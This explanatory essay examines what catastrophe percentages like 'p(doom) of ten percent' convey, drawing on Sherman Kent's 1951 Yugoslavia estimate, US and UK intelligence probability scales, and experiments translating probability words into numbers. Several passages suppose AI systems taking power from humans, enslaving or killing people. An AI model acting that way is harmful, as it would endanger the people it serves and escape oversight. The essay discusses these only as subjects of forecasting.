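# Verbal probability phrases and what figures like ten percent convey in talk about AI risk

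## What it means to put a probability on a catastrophe

A catastrophe percentage is the chance someone gives that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster, as in "There is a ten percent chance that AI kills everyone." AI researchers, company heads and journalists exchange such figures, which range from zero to more than 99 percent. The figures reached a mass audience in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic as millions of people learned that leading researchers routinely discuss odds of 10 or 20 percent. Some listeners took the figures as close to measurements, but a speaker may be reporting a personal degree of belief, or may mean little more than that the danger is serious.

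The usual shorthand for such a figure is p(doom), where p stands for "probability of", as in mathematics. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, explains it as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The earliest known use seems to be a 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and the risks of AI. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay against using such figures, describes the term as an inside joke in those circles that became widely known in 2023, after researchers signed an open letter about the threat from AI. The term has never had an agreed definition, and there is no standard way to calculate the figure, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers.

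### What the sentence leaves open

"Kills everyone" names an event, but "doom" is much less definite. Scribner notes that some people use it to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. A commenter on Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) gave an example in which Alice and Bob both think that AI will very probably take power away from humans without killing them. Alice counts that as doom and says 90%, while Bob doesn't and says 5%, so their figures are far apart even though they expect the same future. A commenter on *Taboo P(doom)* raised another possible reading, in which the figure is the chance that a bad outcome is already inevitable, rather than the chance that it will happen.

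The period matters about as much. If the chance of extinction is 10% in the next decade and stays at 10% in every decade after that, the chance over a century is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If a 10% risk is instead spread evenly over a century, the next decade's share is only about 1%. Omitting "within ten years" from a 10% forecast therefore leaves the next decade's risk uncertain by a factor of about ten. The stated period also varies in public discussion. A headline from The Irish Times, *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), put the deadline less than four years off, in the same month that a researcher at the AI company Anthropic wrote of "the next decade" in a much-reported post. King mentions a podcaster who apparently uses p(doom) for the chance that AI ever kills us.

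Some people give the chance of disaster outright, and others give it on the assumption that someone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone builds it and a 20% chance that everyone dies if they do (and who ignores every other route to extinction) can honestly answer "20 percent" or "10 percent", depending on which question they think they heard. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Stop talking about p(doom)* adds that the chance also depends on what people do about the risk, a condition speakers rarely mention. The chance may be much lower under effective worldwide regulation than if nobody acts, and a single figure blends the two.

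Finally, a listener who hears only the figure cannot tell whose ten percent it is, and estimates vary a good deal between groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a median answer between 40 and 60% before the event began. AI researchers had given a median of 5% to a nearly identical question. The audience had chosen to come to an event on the subject, which probably explains much of the gap.

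The source can also be a chatbot. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) gave 241 language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, a survey question written for AI researchers. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of the models' answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0 to 70% for the researchers. Almost a fifth of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and Kauk concludes that the models are unlikely to have formed independent judgments. When a chatbot says "about ten percent", the figure is probably an average of what people have already written, with most of their disagreement removed.

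### Frequencies and credences

A probability can be an observed frequency, a fact about how often something has happened. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used parish death records to work out that roughly 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. The Cosmos Institute essay begins with Graunt because anyone with the same records could repeat his calculation, and the next year's records could show that it was wrong.

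Probability can also mean a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim. Someone who says a meeting has a 50% chance of being a waste of time is reporting a belief, not a tally of past meetings. A person with a credence of 10% in some event finds it as believable as drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. Credences also have to be consistent with one another. Nobody can coherently put extinction at 10% by 2036 and at 5% by 2046, because the longer period contains the shorter one. But coherence requires little more than this, so two people can read the same papers and arrive at 5% and 95% without either breaking a rule of probability.

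Catastrophe percentages are credences, or degrees of belief, because there is no record of similar cases from which to calculate a frequency. The Cosmos Institute essay argues that if a number need not match any feature of the world, it cannot be wrong about the world, and a listener can learn only about the speaker from it. The essay also credits the philosopher Alan Hájek with a second objection, that a person has to decide what kind of event a one-off event is before putting a probability on it. AI-caused extinction might be a case of "new technology going wrong" or of "species-level catastrophe". Each category suggests a different number, and nothing settles which one to use.

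This seems right about the difficulty but too strong in its conclusion. A surgeon's guess about an operation that no one has tried is also a credence, and a patient who has reason to trust the surgeon's knowledge learns something from it. The patient relies on the reasons behind the guess, and perhaps on the surgeon's record with similar guesses. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objects that most non-technical people hear "10%" from a senior AI researcher and assume it is an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such events.

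### Why nobody can score an extinction forecast

Ordinary forecasts can be checked against a record. Calibration is the match between the probabilities a person states and how often the events occur. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to each of 100 unconnected events, such as a coup in one country and a bank failure in another. If she is well calibrated, about 10 of them will happen. The standard deviation of the count is √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3, so any total between 4 and 16 would be unremarkable. If 40 of the events happen, her figures were too low, and if none do, they were too high. A hundred forecasts are also enough to distinguish 10% from 1%. If the real chance of each event were 1%, the probability of 10 or more happening would be less than one in ten million.

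Superforecasters earn their standing through an unusually accurate record on short-term forecasting questions. The Cosmos Institute essay observes that when one of them gives a ceasefire a 17% chance, the number is useful because the same person has said 17% about hundreds of other things, and roughly 17% of those happened. Calibration describes a forecaster's predictions taken together, so a single forecast cannot be well or badly calibrated.

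Forecasts of human extinction do not fit into a track record, because nobody would be left to score one that came true. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague experts was to tie each forecast to something objective, set a deadline and wait. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, calls waiting "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is everyone's death.

When a predicted catastrophe doesn't happen, people learn very little about whose forecast was better. Suppose one person gives extinction by 2036 a 1% chance and another gives it 10%. If humanity survives past that date, the first person had given that outcome a 99% chance and the second had given it 90%. The likelihood ratio, which measures how far an observation favors one view over another, is 0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1. A listener who initially found the two equally credible should now favor the 1% forecaster by about 52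 to 48. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take more than three centuries of human survival, with both people repeating their forecasts every decade.

Survival does count heavily against forecasts near certainty. Scribner reports that the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of doom at 99.99%. If that figure had a deadline and the deadline passed without a catastrophe, survival would favor a forecast of 10% over it by a ratio of 0.90 / 0.0001, or 9,000. The Cosmos Institute essay asks what outcome could show that a p(doom) of 30% was wrong. That complaint holds for 30%, because survival would favor a forecast of 10% over it by a ratio of only about 1.3. Survival provides little evidence for choosing among the figures that people argue over most, from 1% up to about 50%.

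One way around this is to forecast smaller disasters. Harford describes a project involving Tetlock in which AI forecasters give probabilities for a range of harms from AI, starting at the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. People will still be alive to check these forecasts, and Harford thinks they may well reveal something about the larger risks. How much they reveal is disputed. According to the Cosmos Institute essay, hospital data in the COVID pandemic went into epidemiological models that researchers could test against actual deaths. Nobody has a comparable model linking today's AI failures to human extinction, so a forecaster with an excellent record on billion-pound losses might still be guessing about the risk of extinction.

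### An estimate, a threshold claim or a marker of seriousness

Nobody can check the figure, so it helps to ask what the speaker is using it for. Harford lists small talk, getting attention, building a reputation and, sometimes, making better decisions among the uses of forecasts. People can read a catastrophe percentage in three main ways, and each reading leads to different expectations about how people choose the figure and what they do with it.

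The speaker may be giving an estimate, a credence reported as exactly as they can manage. If so, the figure should rise or fall with the evidence, and it should be higher for a longer period or a broader event. 5% should also mean half as likely as 10%, so that the figure can be used in a calculation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the standard formula for expected loss, E[L] = P(E) × E[L | E], which is the probability of the event times the average loss if it happens, provided that there is no loss otherwise. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, applies this reasoning to small changes in risk. If mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million.

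Some people treat their own figure as a quantity and show how they reached it. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* breaks the question into eleven claims and gives each a probability. The author's own argument yields 42.22%, and the all-things-considered figure is 17.42%. Both had risen since the year before, mostly because the author had dropped a method that, by the author's own account, had shrunk the estimated risk more than tenfold. The decimals mean little when a change of method can move the result so much more than a year of news. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose 10 to 20% is among the most quoted figures, told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

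A threshold claim says that the risk is large enough to act on, whatever its exact size. Speakers who mean this can be expected to prefer wordings like "at least" and "more than", and to give the same advice at 10% as at 20%. Gowers, for example, asks whether he could look his small grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce the risk if he came to believe in a 30% chance that AI would kill everyone within five years. The question would be no easier at 20%. A passage in the forum thread *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* describes a drawback of stating only a lower bound, using a related forecast about when transformative AI will arrive. A bound such as "at least 10%" is easier to defend and is enough to justify the action at hand, but readers never learn the actual estimate and they anchor on the lowest number in the range.

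People may also give a figure by convention, to show that they take the danger seriously, much as they might use a verbal phrase. If so, we would expect them to choose from a few round numbers, change the number little when the period or the event changes, and swap easily between figures and words. King complains that many people use a high p(doom) to signal that they belong to a group. Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, is harsher, arguing that charts and numbers lend "illusory objectivity" to an old kind of prophecy.

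*In partial defence of p(doom)* recommends asking people for their figure because it indicates how serious they think the threat is and opens a conversation about their reasons. Its author considers calibration uninteresting in this context, and gives a figure of about 80% while admitting to being "widely uncalibrated" on such things. Still, the author would explain the basic arguments to someone who answers "less than 1%", and would discuss what to do about the threat with someone who answers "80%". The number therefore conveys some information, though perhaps only enough to sort people's views into three or four levels.

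A single statement can be several of these at once. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (wennerberg, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who saw "a very real possibility (maybe 20%)" that within a year AI would stop people from going about life normally, because they were dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage such as a major war. "A very real possibility" is a probability phrase, an expression that conveys how probable something is without a figure. The American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent once tried to tie such phrases to fixed percentages. Shlegeris uses the phrase to convey how seriously he takes the possibility and adds a number in brackets, and it is hard to say which he would give up first.

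*We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) combines all three. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, estimates "about a 50% chance" that everyone dies because of AI smarter than humans, and gives reasons for that figure. He adds that he is "not claiming precision" and wants to highlight how many basic questions remain unresolved. He also thinks other recent warnings understate how bad the situation is, and he calls for a pause in AI development now. Persuading Irving that the right figure was 30% would correct his estimate but probably wouldn't weaken the case for a pause.

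## "Serious possibility": the 1951 estimate on Yugoslavia and Sherman Kent's scale

In early 1951 American officials wanted to know whether the Soviet bloc was about to invade Yugoslavia. Tito, the country's Communist ruler, had broken with Moscow in 1948, and the neighboring Soviet satellites were building up their armies. On 20 March the intelligence agencies gave senior officials their joint judgment in a National Intelligence Estimate, NIE-29, "Probability of an Invasion of Yugoslavia in 1951".

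The full conclusion survives in the CIA's *Yugoslavia*, a paper from about May 1951. The agencies could not tell whether the Kremlin had decided to attack. It might expect the satellites to win without bringing in the West, it might expect Western support for Tito to make the war not worth fighting, or it might be ready for a general war and attack regardless. Although the agencies thought it impossible to determine which course the Kremlin was likely to take, they had seen enough military and propaganda preparation to believe that "an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 should be considered a serious possibility". The CIA's *NIE-29* (1951), a draft dated 13 February, had said only that the possibility "cannot be overlooked". Someone strengthened the wording over the next five weeks, but neither version gives a figure, so it is hard to tell by how much.

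Sherman Kent sat on the Board of National Estimates, which had overseen the estimate. In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, he recalls that a few days after it appeared, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the Board had had in mind. Kent said his own were about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The chairman was "somewhat jolted", because he and his staff had read "serious possibility" as meaning something much less likely. Kent then asked the other Board members what odds they had meant. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80, the highest was 80 to 20, and the rest were spread in between.

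Kent and a fellow Board member, the lawyer Maxwell Foster, found this more alarming than the planner's misreading, because people who had worked over the sentence together had failed to communicate. NIE-29 was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, and Kent wondered whether the Board had spent five months only seeming to agree on its judgments.

The Board members may have agreed that Washington should prepare for an invasion, since a person who puts the odds at 20% and a person who puts them at 80% can both think so. "Serious possibility" expresses that view quite well, and the sentence was probably sound as a claim that the risk was high enough to prepare for. But the planner had read it as a statement of the odds, and Kent believed the Board had been trying to give odds.

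The agencies used "serious possibility" again on 4 May, in the CIA's *Review of the Conclusions of NIE-29* (1951). Heavy Soviet equipment was still arriving in the satellites, and at least five Bulgarian divisions were now along the Yugoslav border. The agencies didn't think this justified predicting an attack, but they wrote that it gave "added emphasis" to the March conclusion, which they repeated word for word. By Kent's account, the planner had asked his question in March, so Kent presumably already knew how differently people read the phrase. A reader who had taken it to mean 20% could not tell from "added emphasis" whether to raise that figure to 25%, raise it to 50% or leave it unchanged.

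No attack came. In January 1952 the agencies called an attack that year "unlikely", according to Marten van Heuven, a former intelligence officer who introduced the declassified estimates. The outcome favors the Board member at 20% over the one at 80%, but only by 4 to 1, since their estimates implied an 80% and a 20% chance of no attack. The warning may also have helped prevent an attack. The May CIA paper mentions a $29 million grant to Yugoslavia that the President had announced in April.

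### Kent's scale

Kent and Foster decided to give the words fixed values. To explain why, Kent imagines an officer briefing his superiors on a photograph of a new airfield. The officer can state the length of the runway as a fact. His evidence that the airfield is military is circumstantial and makes this perhaps 90% likely, so he says it is "almost certainly" military. It is harder still to judge whether the owners will lengthen the runway, since they may not have decided. Kent thought that the most important sentences in intelligence were mostly uncertain judgments like these, and that readers needed to know how uncertain they were.

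They first chose eleven phrases and attached odds to them. They soon saw that their evidence was too inexact for eleven grades and that readers would miss the distinctions. In their second attempt, they started with the numbers and used five grades between certainty and impossibility.

| Kent's figure | Margin | Resulting band | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | 100% | Certainty |
| 93% | give or take about 6 | 87–99% | Almost certain |
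| 75% | give or take about 12 | 63–87% | Probable |
| 50% | give or take about 10 | 40–60% | Chances about even |
| 30% | give or take about 10 | 20–40% | Probably not |
| 7% | give or take about 5 | 2–12% | Almost certainly not |
| 0% | none | 0% | Impossibility |

Kent left the word "possible" out of his scale. He wanted analysts to use it only for important things whose odds they could not estimate, and never with an adjective. He pointed out that any of ten horses at the starting gate can possibly win, including one with three legs. In ordinary speech, "possible" also suggests fairly low odds, and adding "serious" or "great" raises them by an unknown amount. Kent also suspected that writers chose "serious possibility" because it let them appear to convey something definite while escaping responsibility for any particular judgment.

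On this scale a 10% chance is "almost certainly not", and 15% has no phrase because it falls in the gap between 12 and 20. Kent recognized part of the problem in a footnote, where he wrote that if something important has a 30% chance of being true, an analyst who calls it "improbable" will probably sound much more dismissive than he means to. The problem is worse at 10%. An analyst who gave a nuclear attack a 10% chance and followed the chart would have to write that it would almost certainly not happen. Kent's proposed note to readers warned that such wording still left "an appreciable chance", say five percent or less, which few people would infer from the words alone.

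### Poets and mathematicians

Colleagues resisted, and Kent called them "poets", as opposed to "mathematicians" like himself. The poets thought that a writer on speculative matters could convey only a general sense of them. One told Kent that he was like the sociologists, using artificial definitions to give language a "bogus precision". The poets also wanted to keep "may well" and "distinctly possible" for the flavor they gave a sentence. Kent answered that the flavor was a hint of odds that the writer lacked the evidence to state.

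Kent conceded one argument, that there were probably as many poets among the readers as among the writers, and that these readers would miss the exact meaning a mathematician intended. He wrote that he deplored this.

The chart went up on a few office walls and into a book, but it never became the standard glossary at the back of each estimate that some supporters wanted. Foster left early, some important people ignored the idea, and others laughed at it. Kent came to think the glossary would have been impractical even without opposition, because writers would not limit themselves to five phrases and kept adding synonyms. He recalled that the head of the CIA introduced "we believe" as an equivalent of "probable", and no drafter could tell a director that his revision was not permissible. The mathematicians also disagreed among themselves. Photo-interpreters used "possible" for roughly what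 Kent called "probable".

Military analysts were more willing to use numbers. Marchio (2014), in *If the Weatherman Can*, recounts how the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) came to print Kent's table inside the cover of its estimates. In January 1976 the agency tried putting percentages in some of its reports, with a letter from A to C for confidence in the sources. It surveyed 750 readers, and 128 replied. Most liked the percentages but few liked the letters, so that July the agency dropped the letters and extended the percentages to all major judgments in one of its product lines.

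The practice lasted at least until August 1977 and then faded. Marchio thinks one of the main causes was the departure of the officials who had pushed for it. Demand was also weak. In interviews with 97 producers and consumers of intelligence, published in 1977, few seemed to mind the old wording, even though it meant different things to different people. A DIA analyst from the period said the agency had never consistently tracked the accuracy of its judgments, so nobody could check how well calibrated the judgments were.

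### How readers translated the phrases

Kent's essay appeared alongside a survey that tested whether the words had shared meanings. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark collected answers from 240 intelligence analysts and 63 officials on policy staffs in the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. The analysts saw 41 expressions and assigned each a multiple of 10 from 0 to 100, or marked it "Not Applicable". The policy staffs received a shorter version. Wark counted a consensus when at least 70% of respondents came within 10 points of the most common answer.

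Sixteen of the expressions met that test. "Almost certainly" did best. Its most common translation was 90, and 99% of analysts chose a figure close to that. Analysts most often put "probably" at 75 and policy officials at 70, while both groups most often put "unlikely" at 20. "Some slight chance" was the only expression whose most common translation was 10.

"Serious possibility" was among the other 25 expressions, all of which failed. Analysts' answers had two peaks, and only 49% were within 10 points of 60, the value Wark lists as most frequent. Policy officials most often chose 70, and 55% of their answers were close to it. Most answers ran from 25 to 95. Kent's 65 and most of his colleagues' figures would have fallen within that range.

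The most common value for "possibly" was 50, perhaps partly because Wark recorded the midpoint when someone marked a range. He would therefore record a 50 for a respondent who thought "possibly" covered everything from 10 to 90. He also suspected that people who disliked putting numbers on words had not returned the form. To see whether context mattered, he placed some of the expressions in sentences from real intelligence documents with the names changed. The most common answers stayed within 10 points of those for the phrases alone, although he did not consider this check conclusive.

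A smaller exercise is better known because Richards Heuer's CIA book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) includes a much-reproduced chart of the results. *Measuring Perceptions of Uncertainty* (Palouse Wargaming Journal, 2017) describes how 23 NATO officers used to reading intelligence reports put a probability on each of a series of phrases. They largely agreed about "better than even" and disagreed widely about most of the others. The chart makes the phrases look useless for conveying probability. Wark's results, from thirteen times as many people, show slightly more agreement. But he defined agreement generously, so two readers could put "probably" at 60 and 80 percent and still count as agreeing. Psychologists have since run laboratory studies of the same kind.

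### The American and British scales today

The American and British governments both eventually adopted standard scales of the kind Kent had given up on. In the US, Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires analysts who express a likelihood in words to choose them from one of two parallel lists. British analysts use the "probability yardstick" in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The UN's climate panel has its own scale, with different bands.

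| US terms | US band | UK term | UK band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | about 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | about 40% to under 50% |
| Likely; probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | about 55–75% |
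| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | about 80–90% |
| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | about 95% to under 100% |

Chances of 10% and 15% are both described as "very unlikely" or "highly improbable" in the United States and "highly unlikely" in Britain. An analyst whose estimate of a disaster rose from 10% to 15%, an increase of half, would still use the same words. The two vocabularies also differ on a 40% chance, which an American analyst should call "unlikely" and a British one a "realistic possibility".

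Kent would have struck out "realistic possibility" because he wanted "possibility" used without an adjective. The yardstick at least gives the phrase a value. But UK Defence Intelligence uses it in public updates on the war in Ukraine, which many people will read without the yardstick at hand. They may well guess too low, as the planner did in 1951.

Both systems also rate likelihood separately from confidence, meaning how solid the basis for the judgment is. Analysts use the same phrase for a 10% chance based on good sources and a 10% chance based on a hunch, but give the two judgments different confidence ratings. The American directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. Someone who hears only "ten percent" can't tell how well supported the estimate is.

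A contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, writes that analysts rarely consult the American scale, and calls it restrictive and cumbersome. The contributor has sat through debates over whether something was "likely" or "very likely" when the customer needed to know only that it was likely.

### What rounding into bands loses

Undefined phrases can do harm. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance", and he took the odds to be favorable. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) open *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* with this case, then ask whether figures would still carry more information if everyone knew exactly what the words meant.

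They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. The 380 questions covered events such as elections and nuclear tests. They measured error with the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and what happened. A forecast of 60% scores 0.4² = 0.16 if the event occurs and 0.6² = 0.36 if it doesn't, so lower is better. They then replaced each forecast with the midpoint of the verbal band it fell into and measured how much worse the scores became.

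With the seven official American bands, the average error rose by only 0.7%. It rose by 11.8% with three bands, which is about as much as "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence can distinguish, and by 31.4% with two. Two bands correspond to verbs such as "we assess", which show only that the writer thinks something is more likely than not. Among superforecasters, the most accurate 2% in each year, the average error rose by 6.1% even with the official bands.

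Kent wanted words with agreed values, and for ordinary forecasters the result supports that approach almost as well as it supports figures, because seven well-defined phrases preserved nearly all of what they knew. But the test assumes that every reader knows the bands and takes the midpoint, which is the best case for words. Kennedy and the planner had no bands to consult, and any misreading adds to the losses that Friedman and colleagues measured.

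At the low end, where many catastrophe percentages fall, the benefit of figures depended heavily on who was forecasting. In a version with seven equal bands, rounding forecasts within the lowest band (0 to 14%) raised the superforecasters' error by 86% on average and 32% at the median, partly because their errors there were already tiny. For forecasters as a whole, the average error rose by 3.4% and the median fell slightly. The difference between 2% and 10%, which both fall in that band, was therefore much more informative when it came from the best forecasters than from a typical one.

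Nobody knows which group an AI researcher belongs to when the question is human extinction. The tournament forecasts looked an average of 76 days ahead, and Friedman and colleagues caution that the data cannot show how much precision helps over several years. About three quarters of the forecasts were multiples of five, and they still carried information that the broader bands lost, so a round figure is only weak evidence that the speaker has no real estimate in mind.

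### Does a figure claim too much?

The poets' main reply, little changed since Kent's day, is that a figure suggests the analyst knows more than he does. Friedman and colleagues quote a question from a leading textbook for intelligence analysts about what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". The UK government gives much the same reason for preferring words, saying that most intelligence judgments don't rest on quantitative data and that a number such as 55% could make them look overly precise.

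The poets may be right to worry about how figures affect the analysts who give them, but wrong about the readers who receive them. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested both effects in experiments with national security professionals. Contrary to what the poets would predict, readers who received figures became less willing to back risky actions and more interested in gathering further information. But when the professionals had to estimate probabilities themselves, asking for numbers made their overconfidence worse, especially among those who were least accurate.

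Verbal estimates can be overconfident too. Jeffrey Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyzes more than 60,000 judgments by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. According to ScienceBlog's *Military Leaders Think They Know More Than They Do*, statements that the officials rated 90% likely to be true were true only about 60% of the time. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time, compared with about 7% on Kent's chart. Two minutes of training, in which officials saw how overconfident earlier groups had been, made their judgments significantly more accurate.

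In *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* (1969), Abbot Smith doubted that senior readers paid much attention to qualifiers in any form. If an estimate said something would "probably" happen and it didn't, these readers denounced the estimate as completely wrong. His saddest example was the estimate of 19 September 1962 on whether the Soviet Union would put missiles in Cuba. It discussed the possibility at length and with evident difficulty, but never called it improbable. Robert Kennedy later remembered the estimate as ruling the missiles out "without reservation".

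Smith thought the authors had probably meant that the deployment was unlikely, because it would be out of character for the Soviets and would probably end in disaster for them. They had probably also meant that the matter was so grave that the government should prepare for it anyway. Neither "serious possibility" nor "almost certainly not" conveys both the low probability and the reason to act. Smith supposed that even if the authors had written all this out, readers would still have judged the estimate wrong.

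## Experiments that ask people to turn probability words into numbers

Since the 1960s psychologists have run many experiments on what probability phrases mean to readers. In the basic design, a participant reads a phrase such as "quite likely" and gives the figure from 0 to 100 percent that it conveys to them. Wark's survey of intelligence readers used this design. Some researchers put the phrase in a sentence, and some ask for a range as well as a single figure. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 members of the public statements from American intelligence reports, including one that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" keep getting worse. For each statement, participants gave the lowest, best and highest figures they thought the writers had in mind.

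How researchers ask the question seems to make little difference to the answers. In *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz (1989) asked people for the best single figure for each phrase and the range it could cover. They also asked which phrases people would accept for 5%, 10% and so on up to 95%. The three methods gave very similar results.

In one of the earliest studies, *Empirical Scaling of Common Verbal Phrases Associated with Numerical Probabilities* (1967), Lichtenstein and Newman had 188 people translate 41 phrases into numbers. "Quite likely" came out at 79% and "quite unlikely" at 11%, though symmetry would have put the latter at 21%. Reagan and colleagues also found that "likely" was closer to 50% than "unlikely" was. By Lichtenstein and Newman's figures, a 10% chance is almost exactly "quite unlikely", a phrase that few people would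 choose for a danger they wanted others to act on.

### Stable averages and scattered individuals

*Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) combines the averages from 20 studies of 52 expressions. The participants were mainly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. Although the studies differed in instructions and context, the averages for most expressions varied only modestly across studies. The main exception was "possible", which had distinctly different meanings for different people.

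They also found that "very" roughly halves a phrase's distance from the end of the scale, and that negation does the same but moves the phrase to the other end. If "likely" means 70%, which is 30 points short of 100, then "very likely" is 15 points short, at 85%. "Unlikely" is at 15%, and "very unlikely" is at 7.5%.

Regularities like this encouraged several researchers to propose standard vocabularies. *A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995) mentions one from 1982 by Ruth Beyth-Marom, who studied political forecasters and grouped 19 terms into seven ranges. But a shared vocabulary would have to overcome wide disagreement, since individual readings of "likely" in her data ran from 30% to 80%, according to *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*.

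*The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities*, a meta-analysis by Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues (2022), statistically pooled the results of 21 studies from 1967 to 2018, with samples of 11 to 683 people. It covered the 35 phrases that at least four studies had tested. Their averages were spread fairly evenly from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite". For 29 of the phrases, the studies disagreed by more than chance would explain. The differences weren't necessarily large, but they suggest treating any average as accurate to within perhaps ten points. About half of the samples were made up of students, and only one was made up of patients.

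Computer scientists have since turned this research into reference tables to help chatbots express doubt the way people do. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) pools human ratings of 115 phrases. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) sorts nine phrases into bands based on the averages from Vogel and colleagues. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how people and chatbots express doubt, gives an average and a range for "possible". The table below draws on all three papers and on the studies already described.

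| Phrase | Average translation | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Almost impossible | 10–20% | One person's range: about 10 points |
| Unlikely | 22–29% | Standard deviation between people: 21 points |
| Possible | 37–42% | Uses from 17% to 89%; one person's range: over 50 points |
| Likely | 66–75% | Answers from 50% to 95%; standard deviation: 13 points |
| Very likely | 85% | Standard deviation: 13 points |
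| Almost certain | 92% | One person's range: about 10 points |

The standard deviations come from Wintle and colleagues' experiment. A quarter of their participants saw the official American range printed beside each phrase, so unaided readers probably differ more than the table shows.

Averages can be stable even when people disagree widely. With a standard deviation of 21 points for "unlikely", two readers picked at random will typically differ by about 20 points. The average of 100 readers has a standard error of 21/√100 = 2.1 points, so another hundred readers would produce nearly the same average. But when a single AI researcher calls catastrophe "unlikely", that average is a poor guide to the probability the researcher has in mind.

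The researcher probably uses probability phrases consistently. Vogel and colleagues cite evidence that each person has a fairly stable vocabulary of these phrases, which may differ a great deal from other people's. In one experiment that Wallsten and Budescu describe, 20 people came up with 111 different phrases for 11 probabilities. In 2005 Dhami and Wallsten compared such vocabularies by having people rank their own phrases, and found that phrases with the same rank had similar meanings. If the third-lowest phrase on one person's list is "doubtful" and the third-lowest on another's is "a slim chance", the two people probably mean about the same thing. To use this method, a listener would need the speaker's whole ranked list, which people don't provide with a forecast.

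According to Vogel and colleagues, most people don't realize how much interpretations of probability phrases vary. Wallsten and Budescu call the result an "illusion of communication", in which both sides believe they have understood each other. Kent's colleagues were under the same illusion until he asked them for odds.

### Membership functions

Even for one person, a phrase covers many probabilities. Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986), in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, set out to measure this with membership functions, which give each probability from 0 to 1 a rating for how well the phrase fits it. A rating of 0 means the phrase doesn't fit at all, and 1 means it fits perfectly.

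To construct a membership function, the experimenter chooses a phrase and a context, then shows the participant pairs of spinners, which are wheels divided into sectors whose sizes represent probabilities. For each pair, the participant indicates which spinner the phrase describes better, and by how much. The experimenter converts these comparisons into ratings, setting the best-fitting probability at 1. A simpler method is to have people rate each probability directly. Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox (1987) compared the two methods in *Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases*. Wintle and colleagues used a shortcut, drawing a triangle through each participant's lowest, best and highest figures.

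Here is an invented example. Suppose that a participant called Ana gives these ratings for "possible":

| Probability | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's rating (invented) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |

The ratings add up to 2.8. They don't need to add up to 1, because they measure how well the word fits and are not themselves probabilities. One way to reduce them to a single figure is to take the probability with the highest rating, which is 30%. Another is to average the probabilities, weighting each by its rating:

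(0.1 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.1) / 2.8 = 1.12 / 2.8 = 0.40

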